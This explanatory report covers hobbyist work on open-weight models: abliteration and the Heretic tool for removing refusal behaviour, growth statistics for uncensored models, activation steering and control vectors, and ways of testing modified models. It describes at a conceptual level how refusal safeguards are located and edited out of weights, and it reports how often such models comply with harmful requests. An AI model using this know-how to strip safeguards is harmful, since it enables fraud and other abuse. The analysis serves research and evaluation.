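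Researchers found that much of the effect of refusal training could be isolated to a pattern inside the model and switched off. They wanted to understand how models work and how fragile their safeguards are, but hobbyists saw that they could edit the weights to suppress the pattern permanently, without further training.

Hobbyists had their own code within weeks. They called the method abliteration, a blend of "obliterate" and "ablate", the researchers' word for disabling part of a network. On 13 June 2024 Labonne, whose guide had helped merging spread, explained the method in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* on Hugging Face's community blog. The tutorial credits the blog post in which Arditi and colleagues had already reported the finding. Their formal paper appeared a few days after the tutorial.

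| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Hobbyists fine-tune models on data without refusals |
| April 2024 | Arditi and colleagues publish their finding as a blog post |
| May and June 2024 | Hobbyists share code and explanations; the formal paper follows |
| November 2025 | Models made with Heretic begin to appear in numbers |
| November 2026 | The original Heretic project ends and others continue it |

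The explanation took about seven weeks to appear, and widespread automation took about 19 months. In Sokhansanj's data, the number of uncensored models grew fastest before that automation, in the second half of 2024, just after the tutorials came out. It is hard to say how much the new method contributed, because Meta and Alibaba also released popular model families in those months and the data include repackaged copies. Growth had slowed by summer 2025, and Sokhansanj suggests this was because there were fewer notable new models to modify.

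### How well the older methods worked

Makers of uncensored models could get results without automation. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, all of which could run on high-end consumer hardware. The modified models came from a collection that closed on 9 September 2025, two months before models made with Heretic appeared.

Each model received 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted them and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the standard safety tests because people who make uncensored models may have trained them on those questions. Only three of the requests included a jailbreak attempt.

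GPT-5 then judged whether each model had complied, fully or in part. Sokhansanj judged 300 answers himself and agreed with GPT-5 on 99.7% of them. That makes the scoring better supported than the classifications in the 10a Labs survey.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. One of Sokhansanj's five unmodified models raised the unmodified average by complying with 39% of the requests; the other four averaged about 14%. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had found a similar gap between modified and unmodified models, using different models and questions.

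Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content, perhaps because makers of uncensored models care less about such content. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

However, Sokhansanj did not test every modified model alongside its own base model, so some of the difference may come from the base models rather than the modification. He also chose the 20 models by a formula that favoured large and recent models from a range of families, and they are not necessarily the ones people use most.

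A model that complies with more requests is also not necessarily more dangerous. Some of the requests concerned Chinese rules on social stability, and an answer that breaks such a rule does not necessarily help anyone commit a crime. For plainly criminal requests, Sokhansanj measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer would work. A model that never refuses can still be wrong, and removing refusals may damage its other abilities.

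### Heretic

By late 2025, people with technical skill could already make a model answer most requests, and Heretic made this possible for people without it. Weidmann told NPR that he objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, which he said creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He was also working to keep the program available in case sites like Hugging Face removed models made with it.

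Hobbyists took up Heretic quickly, which shows that the skill required to remove refusals had been holding some of them back. 10a Labs found no models made with the program in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. This overstates the change, because hundreds of hobbyists had published uncensored models before Heretic existed, and a laptop at that price only has enough memory for small models.

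| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New originals a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Producers so far, at the end of the period | About 640 | At least 1,055 |
| New producers a month | About 29 | About 92 |
| Share of originals made with Heretic | None | 55.5% in November, 54% in early 2026 |

The producer totals count every account that had published an uncensored model since January 2024, including those that had since stopped, so they can only rise. The monthly number of new producers, calculated here from the totals, is more informative, and it roughly tripled.

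### How much of the growth came from Heretic?

If Heretic accounted for 54% of 338 originals a month, people were making about 183 with it and 155 without it. The 155 made without it would still be well above the earlier total of 89. By this estimate, Heretic accounted for about three quarters of the increase and other methods for the rest.

The periods do not match exactly, since the average of 338 begins in November and the 54% covers only January to early March. If the 132 models made with Heretic in November were 55.5% of that month's originals, there were about 238 originals in all, of which about 106 were made without it. Production by other methods was therefore only a little above its long-run average when Heretic arrived, and it seems to have risen afterwards. There is no sign that Heretic mainly replaced older methods, since production without it should then have fallen.

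However, some of those 155 may be Heretic models whose makers did not say so. 10a Labs relied on what makers disclosed, and 17% of the originals in the survey show signs of abliteration, but their makers named no tool. If the same share held in recent months, that would be about 57 models a month. If all of those were made with Heretic, 98 would have been made by other means, close to the old level, and Heretic would explain nearly all the growth. Another 21% of originals give no indication of method. Heretic therefore probably accounts for at least three quarters of the increase, but how much more is unknown.

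Heretic's effect on the number of producers is less clear. 10a Labs credit it with increasing the number from 640 to over 1,055, but their other figures don't support this. Producers published roughly 1,500 originals after October 2025. If 55% of those were made with Heretic, that is about 830 models. Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, so there were about 180 of them. Even if all 180 were new to the practice, they would make up fewer than half of the 415 newcomers. The other newcomers must have used other methods or left Heretic out of their descriptions.

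Better coding assistants could have drawn people in, and so could the abliteration guides, which had been online for more than a year. New base models also gave people a reason to start. Surveying first-time producers about what they used and why they began then would do more to explain the increase than further counting.

### From occasional projects to routine

Heretic users were more likely to publish more than one model than people who used fine-tuning. About 49% of Heretic users published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning, even though Heretic users had less than five months to publish a second. Fine-tuning takes more work, so people may try it once and decide it isn't worth repeating.

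A few very active accounts raise the average. One used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, almost one a day. At that rate, removing refusals resembles redistributors' practice of converting every new release to GGUF. Businesses also use the modified models. 10a Labs found a commercial service selling access to a model whose refusals had been removed with Heretic.

Abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways, according to an NPR report on findings by researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. In late April 2026 the centre demonstrated such models to members of the US House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that the software was available "on kind of the black market", but NPR pointed out that it was on Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the best-known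 sites in the industry.

### Which models people choose

Producers modify whichever models are popular. Among new uncensored repositories whose origin 10a Labs could identify, the share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for four fifths of the Chinese total. Sokhansanj found a similar shift, with Qwen's share almost doubling to 32% after March 2025.

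Qwen is the most modified family in general, so the use of Chinese models for refusal removal does not mean that people seek them out because their refusals are easier to remove. Producers also differ in which models they start from. The one with the most copied models takes 61% of its starting points from Chinese families, while the account that modified 72 families takes 83% from Western ones.

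Hardware further limits the choice of model. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey, because they run on ordinary graphics cards and laptops. Most uncensored models are therefore far less capable than the best open-weight models, so their number is a poor guide to how much the typical one could help somebody with a difficult and dangerous project.

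### When a maintainer is gone

The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann died in November 2026. The original Heretic project ended that month, and other people have continued it.

The change is too recent for figures to show whether production has fallen, but the earlier numbers give some idea of how much the practice depends on Heretic. In early 2026, people were making roughly 155 originals a month without it. If Heretic had disappeared then and nobody had replaced it, that output would still have exceeded the monthly total from before it existed. The lower estimate of 98 would also have been slightly above the old level. Copies of the program still work, and uncensored models already in circulation are unaffected.

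Keeping up with new models is harder. Developers sometimes change how a model is built, and somebody then has to adapt the tools. Interest in a new model lasts only about six weeks on average, so a delay of two or three months would miss most of the demand. Experienced producers could adapt their own code, but newcomers who rely on Heretic would have to wait for them.

People kept redistributing models after a similar loss. TheBloke published many of the most popular quantized models of 2023 and later became much less active, as Sokhansanj notes. Others took over, and one account has since published 2,905 copies of uncensored models alone. The comparison is imperfect because converting a model is simpler than maintaining a program that edits it, but Heretic's successors start with working code and a method that has been public since 2024.

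For each of the next few model releases, researchers could record how long the first uncensored version takes to appear and how many accounts publish one in the first six weeks, then compare the results with releases from early 2026. If the first versions appear as quickly as before but fewer newcomers publish their own, that would mean beginners need Weidmann's project more than experts, who can manage without it.

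## What is steering, and how is it shared?

Steering uses the same kind of direction in a model's activations as abliteration, but applies it only while the model runs. People use steering to make a model more cheerful, terser or gloomier, and share the directions as control vectors.

### How a control vector works

To make a model more cheerful, a hobbyist first writes pairs of prompts that differ only in mood, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad". The software runs the model on both prompts in each pair, records the activations in each layer and subtracts the sad ones from the happy ones. This cancels out what the two prompts have in common, so the difference should mostly reflect the mood. The difference from a single pair would also reflect incidental wording, so people usually combine the differences from a hundred or more pairs, most simply by averaging them. The result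 is the control vector, usually with a separate list of numbers for each layer.

The software then adds the vector to the activations as the model writes:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the happy and sad prompts produce (3, 4) and (1, 5) in one pair, and (5, 2) and (1, 3) in another. The differences are (2, −1) and (4, −1), and their average, (3, −1), is the steering vector. Adding it at a strength of 1 changes an activation of (1, 2) to (4, 1), and a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 1.5). A strength of −1 gives (−2, 3), which pushes the model towards sadness.

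At a strength of 10, the activation becomes (31, −8), far from anything the prompts produced. The later layers were trained only on activations of ordinary size, so their output becomes unreliable. The vector also outweighs the original activation, which held information about the user's request. A model steered too strongly therefore tends to ignore the prompt or repeat itself.

### Turning the strength up and down

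Theia Vogel shows these stages with a vector for honesty in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*. Vogel asked a small model from the French company Mistral what it would tell its boss if it was late for work because it had been out late at a party. At a strength of −0.3, the excuse mentioned only a "social gathering". At −1.5, the party became a work event, and at −2 the answer included a green sky and a trip to the moon. At +3, the model kept repeating a phrase about a global pandemic.

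Vogel argues that prompts, unlike control vectors, have no adjustable strength, because it is hard to specify in words how bold a lie should be. A control vector also acts on every token, so users cannot easily override it with their messages. When a model with a vector for loyalty to a car dealership was asked about the seventh planet, it answered about the seventh car in stock.

A vector's name is only its maker's guess at what the vector does. When Vogel asked the model whether someone who wanted to avoid prison had honest intentions, the honesty vector changed the model's judgment of that person. A vector meant to make the model more self-aware made it talk about human emotions. Anyone who downloads a vector faces the same uncertainty, usually without having seen the prompts used to make it.

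Vogel's examples are single answers, and readers have to judge for themselves how much the style changed. Length is easier to measure. DS4's *Directional Steering*, the manual for a program released in 2026, describes a vector made from 100 pairs of terse and detailed prompts. Asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering and 67 at the terse setting. A setting for longer answers added only four words, but a stronger one stretched the answer to another question from 44 words to 171. (The program uses a variant of the formula, which scales up or down whatever terseness the activation already contains.)

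### From research code to creative writing

Activation addition, one of the first versions of steering, needed only two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes taking the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, multiplying it by a chosen strength and adding it at one layer. Layers near the middle of the model worked best. In October 2023, *Representation Engineering*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere, presented a broader set of methods for detecting and controlling traits such as honesty. The researchers published their code but wrote mainly for people who study AI safety.

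Vogel introduced hobbyists to the idea in January 2024 with the article and a free library, *repeng* (2024). The method came from the October paper, but Vogel reduced it to a few lines of code and about a minute of computing. Vogel illustrated it with a model that wrote as if on psychedelic drugs. Willison's blog brought the article to a wider audience in February.

People who run GGUF files also needed support for these vectors in llama.cpp, which added it in the first half of 2024. On 15 June its developers added *cvector-generator* (2024), a tool for making vectors directly from GGUF models. Before that, some hobbyists were sharing their own changes to the software. In March, ChuckMcSneed posted *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng* on *miqu-control-vectors*, trollkotze's page of vectors for a model called Miqu. The post asked trollkotze to upload the patches, and trollkotze did.

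Writing fiction became one of the main uses of steering. In 2024, jukofyork published vectors for seven models in *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.1*, and later versions covered more models and traits. llmixer's *ExllamaV2-Control-Vectors* lets people use the vectors in a program that did not support them. gghfez adapted jukofyork's code in *gemma-3-control-vectors* to make vectors for Google's Gemma 3.

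gghfez includes a sample story written with the nihilism vector turned up "too high". The prompt asked for an uplifting story about a girl walking home from work. The model wrote about a weary waitress who passes a tower of plastic flamingos, "a monument to suburban despair". The prose is perfectly fluent, so a vector can override the user's request well before the text breaks down.

For writers, the useful range may be just below that point. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026) made vectors inspired by the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. At moderate strength, the vectors gave a small Llama model's stories a more literary style.

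### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. They work like Vogel's vectors, but the procedure for making them is more automatic and includes a check that the trait actually appears. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the procedure to 240 traits:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of instructions for each trait, one to encourage it and one to suppress it.
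2. The model under study writes 2,400 responses with the trait encouraged and 2,400 with it suppressed.
3. A scoring system rates how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers drop traits for which the instructions make too little difference.
4. For the remaining traits, they average the activations over each set of responses. The difference between the two averages is the trait's vector.

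Some traits suit steering better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compares readings from persona vectors with how strongly a model's instructions called for each trait. The readings accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy, formality, funniness and two other traits, but only 34% for hallucination (inventing false information). A vector for formality is therefore more likely to affect the trait it is named after than one for truthfulness.

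*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that ordinary steering makes text less coherent, and that steering only a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) avoids much of this loss. Hobbyists' tools mostly steer whole layers, so their users do not yet benefit from this.

Individuals soon began using persona vectors. Steering normally requires special software every time the model runs. In *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (December 2025), darshanmakwana412 set out to avoid this by training a model to behave as if a persona vector were always active, which would produce an ordinary modified model. Anthropic's influence on other projects is harder to establish. For example, ho4040, a member of the community group Modulabs Persona Lab, is building a tool to make models more extroverted or introverted, but it uses an older method of contrasting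 examples.

In May 2026 the programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, released DwarfStar 4 (DS4), the program with the verbosity vector. It has steering built in and runs only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke saw this as many engineers' first practical chance to steer a strong model. Earlier open models had rarely seemed worth steering, and companies that sell access to closed models do not let customers change the activations.

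### Sharing a vector and sharing a merge

A control vector works only with the model it was made for, unlike a merged model, which is a complete set of weights. DS4's steering file holds 4,096 numbers for each of 43 layers, or about 0.7 MB. The most compressed version of the model takes up 81 GB, according to antirez in *ds4.c*, so it is about 115,000 times larger than the steering file.

| | Merged model | Control vector |
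|---|---|---|
| What people share | A complete set of weights | A list of numbers for each layer |
| Typical size | 14 GB for 7 billion weights at 16 bits | Under 1 MB |
| What the user needs | Software that runs the model | The right model, and software that supports steering |
| Adjusting the effect | Make a new merge | Change the strength |
| Switching it off | Load a different model | Set the strength to zero |
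| Place on the Hub | Usually its own repository | Its own repository, a folder in one, or none |

A merge recipe is also tiny, but its user has to download all the parents and carry out the merge.

A vector fits only one model and its close copies, because each model arranges its activations differently. A vector of the wrong length won't work at all, and one of the right length would usually point in a meaningless direction in an unrelated model. As an example of a close copy, gghfez's instructions apply vectors made from Gemma 3 to a 4-bit version that can no longer read images. Vectors are less certain to work on a new release, even one from the same family. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a trait's vector keeps changing throughout the first stage of training, though mostly early on, and that these changes correspond to different versions of the trait.

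Vectors therefore go out of date as hobbyists move on to new models. The prompts and code for creating them stay useful for longer; gghfez, for example, reused jukofyork's code. Somebody who has the prompts and code can make a new vector in minutes. People who track only the finished vector files will miss much of what hobbyists share.

Steering also tends to be less dependable than training. *persona cartography charting language model personality* describes steering as brittle but needing few resources, and fine-tuning as possibly more robust but resource-intensive and inflexible. A hobbyist who wants to try ten personalities in an evening will probably prefer steering, but one who wants a personality to hold up over months of use may prefer to train it in.

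### Why steering is hard to count

Steering doesn't fit the usual way of counting modified models, which treats each change in behaviour as producing a new set of weights. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four ways a model can relate to its base (adapter, merge, quantized version or fine-tune) and has no category for control vectors. The Hub lists gghfez's vectors as a quantized version of Gemma 3, although they contain none of its weights, so anyone who relies on these labels would count gghfez as a redistributor of Gemma 3.

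Research based on the same categories has the same gap. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees of models on Hugging Face, including one with 147 members that starts from an IBM model. The links in these trees represent fine-tunes, quantizations and adapters, so a control vector would either be missing or be mislabeled as one of these.

Even if repositories were labelled correctly, counting them would be a poor way to count modifications. The first set by jukofyork is one repository with folders for seven models, so it could count as one modification or at least seven. Users can also combine vectors without publishing anything. Five vectors, each set to positive, negative or off, give 243 versions of one model.

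Many vectors never reach the Hub. People can make them at home, send them over Discord or include them in a program on GitHub. A researcher could search the Hub for files whose technical description lists their architecture as "controlvector", as it does for gghfez's vectors. This would be better than searching by name, but it would miss DS4's files, which use a different format.

Knowing which weights a service runs is also not enough to predict its behaviour. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes how steering made a small Qwen model act like a chat assistant, although the model had been through only the first stage of training. Its weights were still exactly those Alibaba had published, so checking them would not reveal the change. Counts of modified models therefore set a lower limit on how many altered versions people use, and nobody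 knows how much higher the true number is.

### How many people steer their models?

There is no good measure of how widely steering is used. repeng had 493 stars on GitHub by December 2024, which indicates interest among programmers but doesn't measure regular use. DwarfStar 4 gained 7,106 stars within five days, according to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, but those stars were for the whole program, and steering is a small part of it.

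Download figures are no more helpful. gghfez's vectors had 308 downloads in a month. *Vivy1*, an experimental project from August 2026 that includes a vector for Gemma 4, had 11. PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0*, an undated listing on a software company's site, gives 246,637 downloads for one version of jukofyork's set, but does not explain what period the figure covers or how the company obtained it.

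The history of llama.cpp offers indirect evidence that not many hobbyists depend on steering. In mid-2024 its developers discovered that they had forgotten to connect control vectors to several models, including Qwen2. In 2026 a release added support "where missing" for models including Qwen3.5. Qwen is the family hobbyists modify most, so if many of them depended on steering, somebody would probably have fixed these gaps sooner. But people can steer with other programs, and the missing support may itself have kept them from trying.

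Steering is probably a minority interest, mainly because prompting is easier. Goedecke notes that someone who wants shorter answers can just ask for them. He thinks more ambitious uses may not work, because a vector for something as complicated as intelligence might have to contain almost as much as the model itself. The adjustable strength of Vogel's vectors still helps writers who want a slightly gloomier tone without rewording a prompt, but most people have less need for such fine control.

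Goedecke expected any practical uses to become clear within six months, a period that ended in November 2026. He also wondered whether hobbyists would rush to publish vectors for each popular model, as they already do with quantized versions. It is impossible to tell whether that rush has begun without a count that includes vectors shared outside the Hub.

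## How do members test modified models, and how good are the tests?

Merging, refusal removal and steering can change a model in ways its maker did not intend. To find out what has changed, hobbyists try models themselves, read each other's reports, consult leaderboards, run standard benchmarks, count refusals and compare a model's predictions with those of its base model. Each of these methods misses some changes, and a model can become very popular while doing badly on several of the tests.

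### Trying a model and comparing notes

The simplest test is to download a model and use it for a while. This lets people judge the model for their own purposes and on qualities that benchmarks leave out, such as humour. Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Benj Edwards, who argued that benchmarks don't convey what a model is like to use and that side-by-side voting is a better way to judge one.

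But informal trials rarely settle a disagreement. On the forum Hacker News, hleszek called refusal removal a solved problem for open-weight models. jakkos replied that every model they had tried with this modification was less capable and still refused many requests. They may have used different models, prompts or settings, and neither described a test that the other could repeat. Someone who tries only the modified model also can't tell whether the original would have made the same mistakes.

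Blind voting avoids some of these problems. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls Chatbot Arena the main site for "vibes-based evaluation". People there compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. But votes on single answers favour answers that make a good first impression. Goedecke gives the example of Llama 4. Meta entered a special version that wrote long answers full of emojis, and it ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

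Surge AI, which runs a rival writing leaderboard judged by experts, says that voters often spend only seconds on each comparison and miss faults in longer texts. In one story, for example, a character sat down in a diner booth and later fell out of a chair.

### Community leaderboards

The best-known ranking of uncensored models is the UGI Leaderboard, short for Uncensored General Intelligence. DontPlanToEnd, who runs it on Hugging Face, scores models on how much controversial information they know and will give. The leaderboard had about 1,810 likes in June 2026, and makers regularly ask for their models to be added. DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. This guards against the kind of contamination that probably helped merges climb the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it also means outsiders cannot check the questions.

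One score measures willingness to answer, from 0 to 10. In a discussion titled *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a member complained that a model with a score of 8.5 had seemed less censored in their own trials than one with a perfect 10. Another member, AphidHf, noticed that the scores were all multiples of 10/11 and worked out that they were based on 11 questions. Scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 therefore meant 11, 10 and 9 acceptable answers, and those differences are too small to tell the models apart. A model that would answer 80% of all such questions has about a 9% chance of answering all 11.

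DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the request for error margins, because the settings made each model give nearly the same answers every time. AphidHf replied that the uncertainty came from the choice of questions, since 11 questions written by someone else on the same topics would have produced different scores. DontPlanToEnd agreed that the willingness score needed more questions and was already planning a larger test. The scores may therefore be more reliable now.

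Leaderboards also give people a reason to modify models. One Hugging Face user urged others to remove the refusals from a large new model, saying the result might take first place on the UGI Leaderboard. The user based this on a correlation between two of the leaderboard's scores, but admitted that the correlation might not hold.

Most creative-writing leaderboards use language models as judges. On EQ-Bench's leaderboard, each model responds to 32 prompts three times, according to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogues benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then grades the pieces and compares them in pairs. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes another ranking, in which seven language models grade each story on 16 questions. Every story must include ten specified elements. The shared requirements make stories easier to compare, but they also reward models for following instructions.

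*LitBench*, a paper from 2026, tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best ready-made judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which EQ-Bench uses. It agreed with people 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges trained specially for the task reached 78%. No judge could reach 100%, because readers disagree with each other. A ranking built on many comparisons can still separate good writers from bad ones, but small differences in rank mean little. Using seven judges reduces the effect of their individual quirks, but not of any tastes they share.

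To score writing for the UGI Leaderboard, DontPlanToEnd rated stories personally and trained a program to predict those ratings from measurable features of the text. The score reflected one person's taste, and DontPlanToEnd planned to replace it.

### Counting refusals

To test whether refusal removal has worked, people send the modified model a list of requests that the original would decline and count the refusals. A short list can easily miss occasional refusals. If a model refuses none of 52 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5.6% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing the test: (1 − 0.056)^52 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, someone who made 20 such requests would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one refusal. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 requests without a refusal, and even then the requests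 would have to resemble what users actually ask.

Test results also depend on how people count refusals. The simplest method is to search the responses for phrases such as "I can't". This misses refusals in unusual wording, and it can count nonsense as an answer.

Tests by Abliterlitics, a one-person open-source project, show how large these errors can be. Its *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, published in August 2026, compares 12 modified versions of a Google model with about 12 billion weights. *Gemma 4 E4B* is a similar comparison of 23 versions of a smaller model. The project chose popular and recent versions and ran the same tests on them and the original models. One test gave each model 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and another language model judged the responses.

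For one version of the larger model, the keyword count was 13.3 points below the judge's count, and for another it was 8 points above. These errors were large enough to change how the versions ranked. Settings also affected the results: when the tester explicitly switched on the original model's reasoning mode, its compliance by keyword count rose from 18.8% to 33.5%, with no change to the weights.

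A disagreement between two automatic methods does not show which is right, though Abliterlitics calls the judge's verdicts trustworthy. The judge also read the model's reasoning, and could count a request as answered even if the model never reached a final answer. For one version, at least 39 of the 359 responses counted as compliant must have lacked a final answer. SpeechMap, a public project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, also analysed how its results changed when it switched judges. A person can check a sample of the verdicts, as Sokhansanj did for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

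The mix of requests also affects the total. A quarter of the HarmBench requests concern copyrighted text, and the smaller original Gemma complied with all 100 of these but only 23 of the other 300. Its overall compliance rate was therefore 30.8%, but it would have been 7.7% without the copyright requests.

### KL divergence

Hobbyists also want to know how much a modification has changed a model's ordinary behaviour. For this they often use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far a modified model's predictions differ from those of its base model. If *P* holds the base model's probabilities for the possible next tokens and *Q* holds the modified model's, the formula is:

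KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × ln(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

The sum runs over every possible token *i*. Suppose there are only three, and the base model gives them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the modified model gives them (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.108. The second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.081. The third contributes nothing, because its probability is the same in both models. The total is about 0.027 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.029, so the order matters.

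A KL divergence of zero means that the modified model and its base make identical predictions. At 0.027, the modified model gives the tokens its base would choose about 3% less probability than the base does, on a geometric average. The most heavily altered version of the 12-billion-weight Gemma had a KL divergence of 2.28, so it gave those tokens only about a tenth of the probability that the base did.

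KL divergence is popular because it is quick to compute and needs no answer key. But Abliterlitics, following common practice, measured it on only the first token of the response to each of 100 harmless prompts. A model could start normally, go wrong 200 words later and still get an excellent score. An average can also hide the fact that a few prompts account for most of the change. One version of the larger Gemma had an average of 0.84 but a median of 0.08.

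KL divergence is also a poor guide to how often a model refuses. One version with a KL divergence of 0.06 complied with 72.5% of the harmful requests, and the version with 2.28 complied with 67.0%. It doesn't reliably predict damage either, although Abliterlitics calls it the most important measure. In Abliterlitics's own results for the smaller Gemma, a fine-tuned version with a KL divergence of only 0.07 lost 12.5 points on a difficult exam, while another version, with 0.30, lost less than one point.

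Published figures are hard to compare. Ten makers in the second comparison had stated a KL divergence on their model cards, and their figures differed from Abliterlitics' measurements by factors of 2.8 to 89. Nine of the ten figures were higher, which made those models look worse than Abliterlitics' measurements did. Different prompts explain much of the discrepancy. Two KL figures are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and software.

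### Losses on standard benchmarks

Benchmarks show damage more directly. The following table shows how the modified versions' scores differed from the original's, in percentage points, based on both Abliterlitics comparisons. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. TruthfulQA contains questions whose popular answers are wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

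| Benchmark | 12 versions: median | 12 versions: worst | 23 versions: median | 23 versions: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −1.9 | −22.4 | −0.6 | −12.5 |
| GSM8K | −0.9 | −28.8 | +0.5 | −26.5 |
| IFEval | +0.2 | −11.3 | −2.8 | −14.6 |
| TruthfulQA | −4.9 | −17.2 | −5.7 | −15.7 |

The typical version lost little except on TruthfulQA, while the worst ones lost a great deal on everything. Refusal removal therefore doesn't always ruin a model, but a user who picks a version at random runs a real risk of getting a bad one. (Four of the 23 versions of the smaller Gemma left its refusals largely in place. They included models fine-tuned for other purposes, and one of these had the 12.5-point loss on MMLU-Pro.)

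Some of the damage appears only when a model reasons at length. Gemma 4 works through a problem before it answers, and sometimes it repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. The original 12-billion-weight model did this on 7.6% of the mathematics problems. Eight modified versions had similar rates, but the other four had rates between 19.6% and 38.2%. KL divergence did not reliably predict which versions would get stuck. A version with a value of 0.24 got stuck on 19.6% of the problems, while one with 0.28 got stuck on 6.9%, fewer than the original.

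The version that got stuck in loops most often solved 53.1% of all the problems, compared with the original's 82.0%. Of the problems it finished, it solved 86.0%, compared with the original's 88.7%. Abliterlitics concludes that its mathematical ability was almost intact and that the loops were the problem. This may be too generous, because if the model got stuck mostly on hard problems, the ones it finished were easier than average.

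A score can also depend on how a model formats its answers. One version of the smaller Gemma scored 60.4% on GSM8K when answers had to be in a set format, and 81.0% when the software accepted the last number in the answer. It could do much of the mathematics but often ignored the format. The difference would matter more to someone who feeds the answers into another program than to someone who just reads them.

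Abliterlitics also tested a Reddit user's claim that models made with Heretic and related tools were "socially lobotomized", meaning that they understood social situations less well. It grouped the benchmarks into academic and everyday tasks, and considers the claim refuted because badly damaged versions lost roughly four to five times as much on the academic tasks as on the everyday ones.

The results cast doubt on a general loss of social understanding, but they can't rule out awkwardness that a person might notice in a chat, because none of the tests involves a conversation. Two of the four everyday benchmarks cover physical common sense and school science, which are hardly social. The most social test in the set measures whether models recognise sarcasm, and one of the versions the claim was about lost 16.9 points on it.

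### Does the damage come from careless work?

If the damage comes from careless work, it should disappear as people get better at modifying models, but if removing refusals itself causes it, every uncensored model will have some.

One independent tester tried to separate the two in a pair of experiments. The first tested a widely downloaded modified version of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. The version's maker had described the method as crude. It scored 0.7 points below the original on the MMLU exam, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On TruthfulQA, it scored 5.8 or 6.9 points lower, depending on the scoring rule.

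The tester guessed that three quarters of the TruthfulQA loss came from careless work. For the second experiment, they made their own version with the researchers' original method, which includes a check for damage to ordinary behaviour, and tested all three models together. Under the second scoring rule, the crude version lost 7.0 points and the careful one lost 6.2, which suggests that carelessness accounted for only about an eighth of the loss.

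The careful version refused none of 39 test requests, so it had not kept its score by continuing to refuse, although that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 7.4%. But the experiment covered only one model and one careful attempt, and a gap of less than a point is too small to separate the effects of carelessness and the method precisely.

The tester suggests that TruthfulQA scores fall because the questions involve misinformation, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics on which developers also train models to be cautious. The Abliterlitics results fit this explanation. All 35 modified versions scored below their original on TruthfulQA, including those that lost almost nothing on other tests. The four that kept most of their refusals lost only 0.7 to 3.3 points.

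On other benchmarks, modified versions of the same model lost anywhere from zero to more than 20 points. Differences that large must come from how people modified the models, so better methods can prevent the worst damage, but they may not prevent a modest loss of truthfulness.

### Changes that the usual tests miss

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in judgement on a subject unrelated to refusals. The study used two original models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, and a modified version of each by the same maker. Playing the research director of an investment fund, each model read the same analysts' briefs and debate, then predicted whether a Polish company's shares would rise or fall. Each model made every decision five times, for 60 companies over 18 weeks, which gave 21,600 decisions in total.

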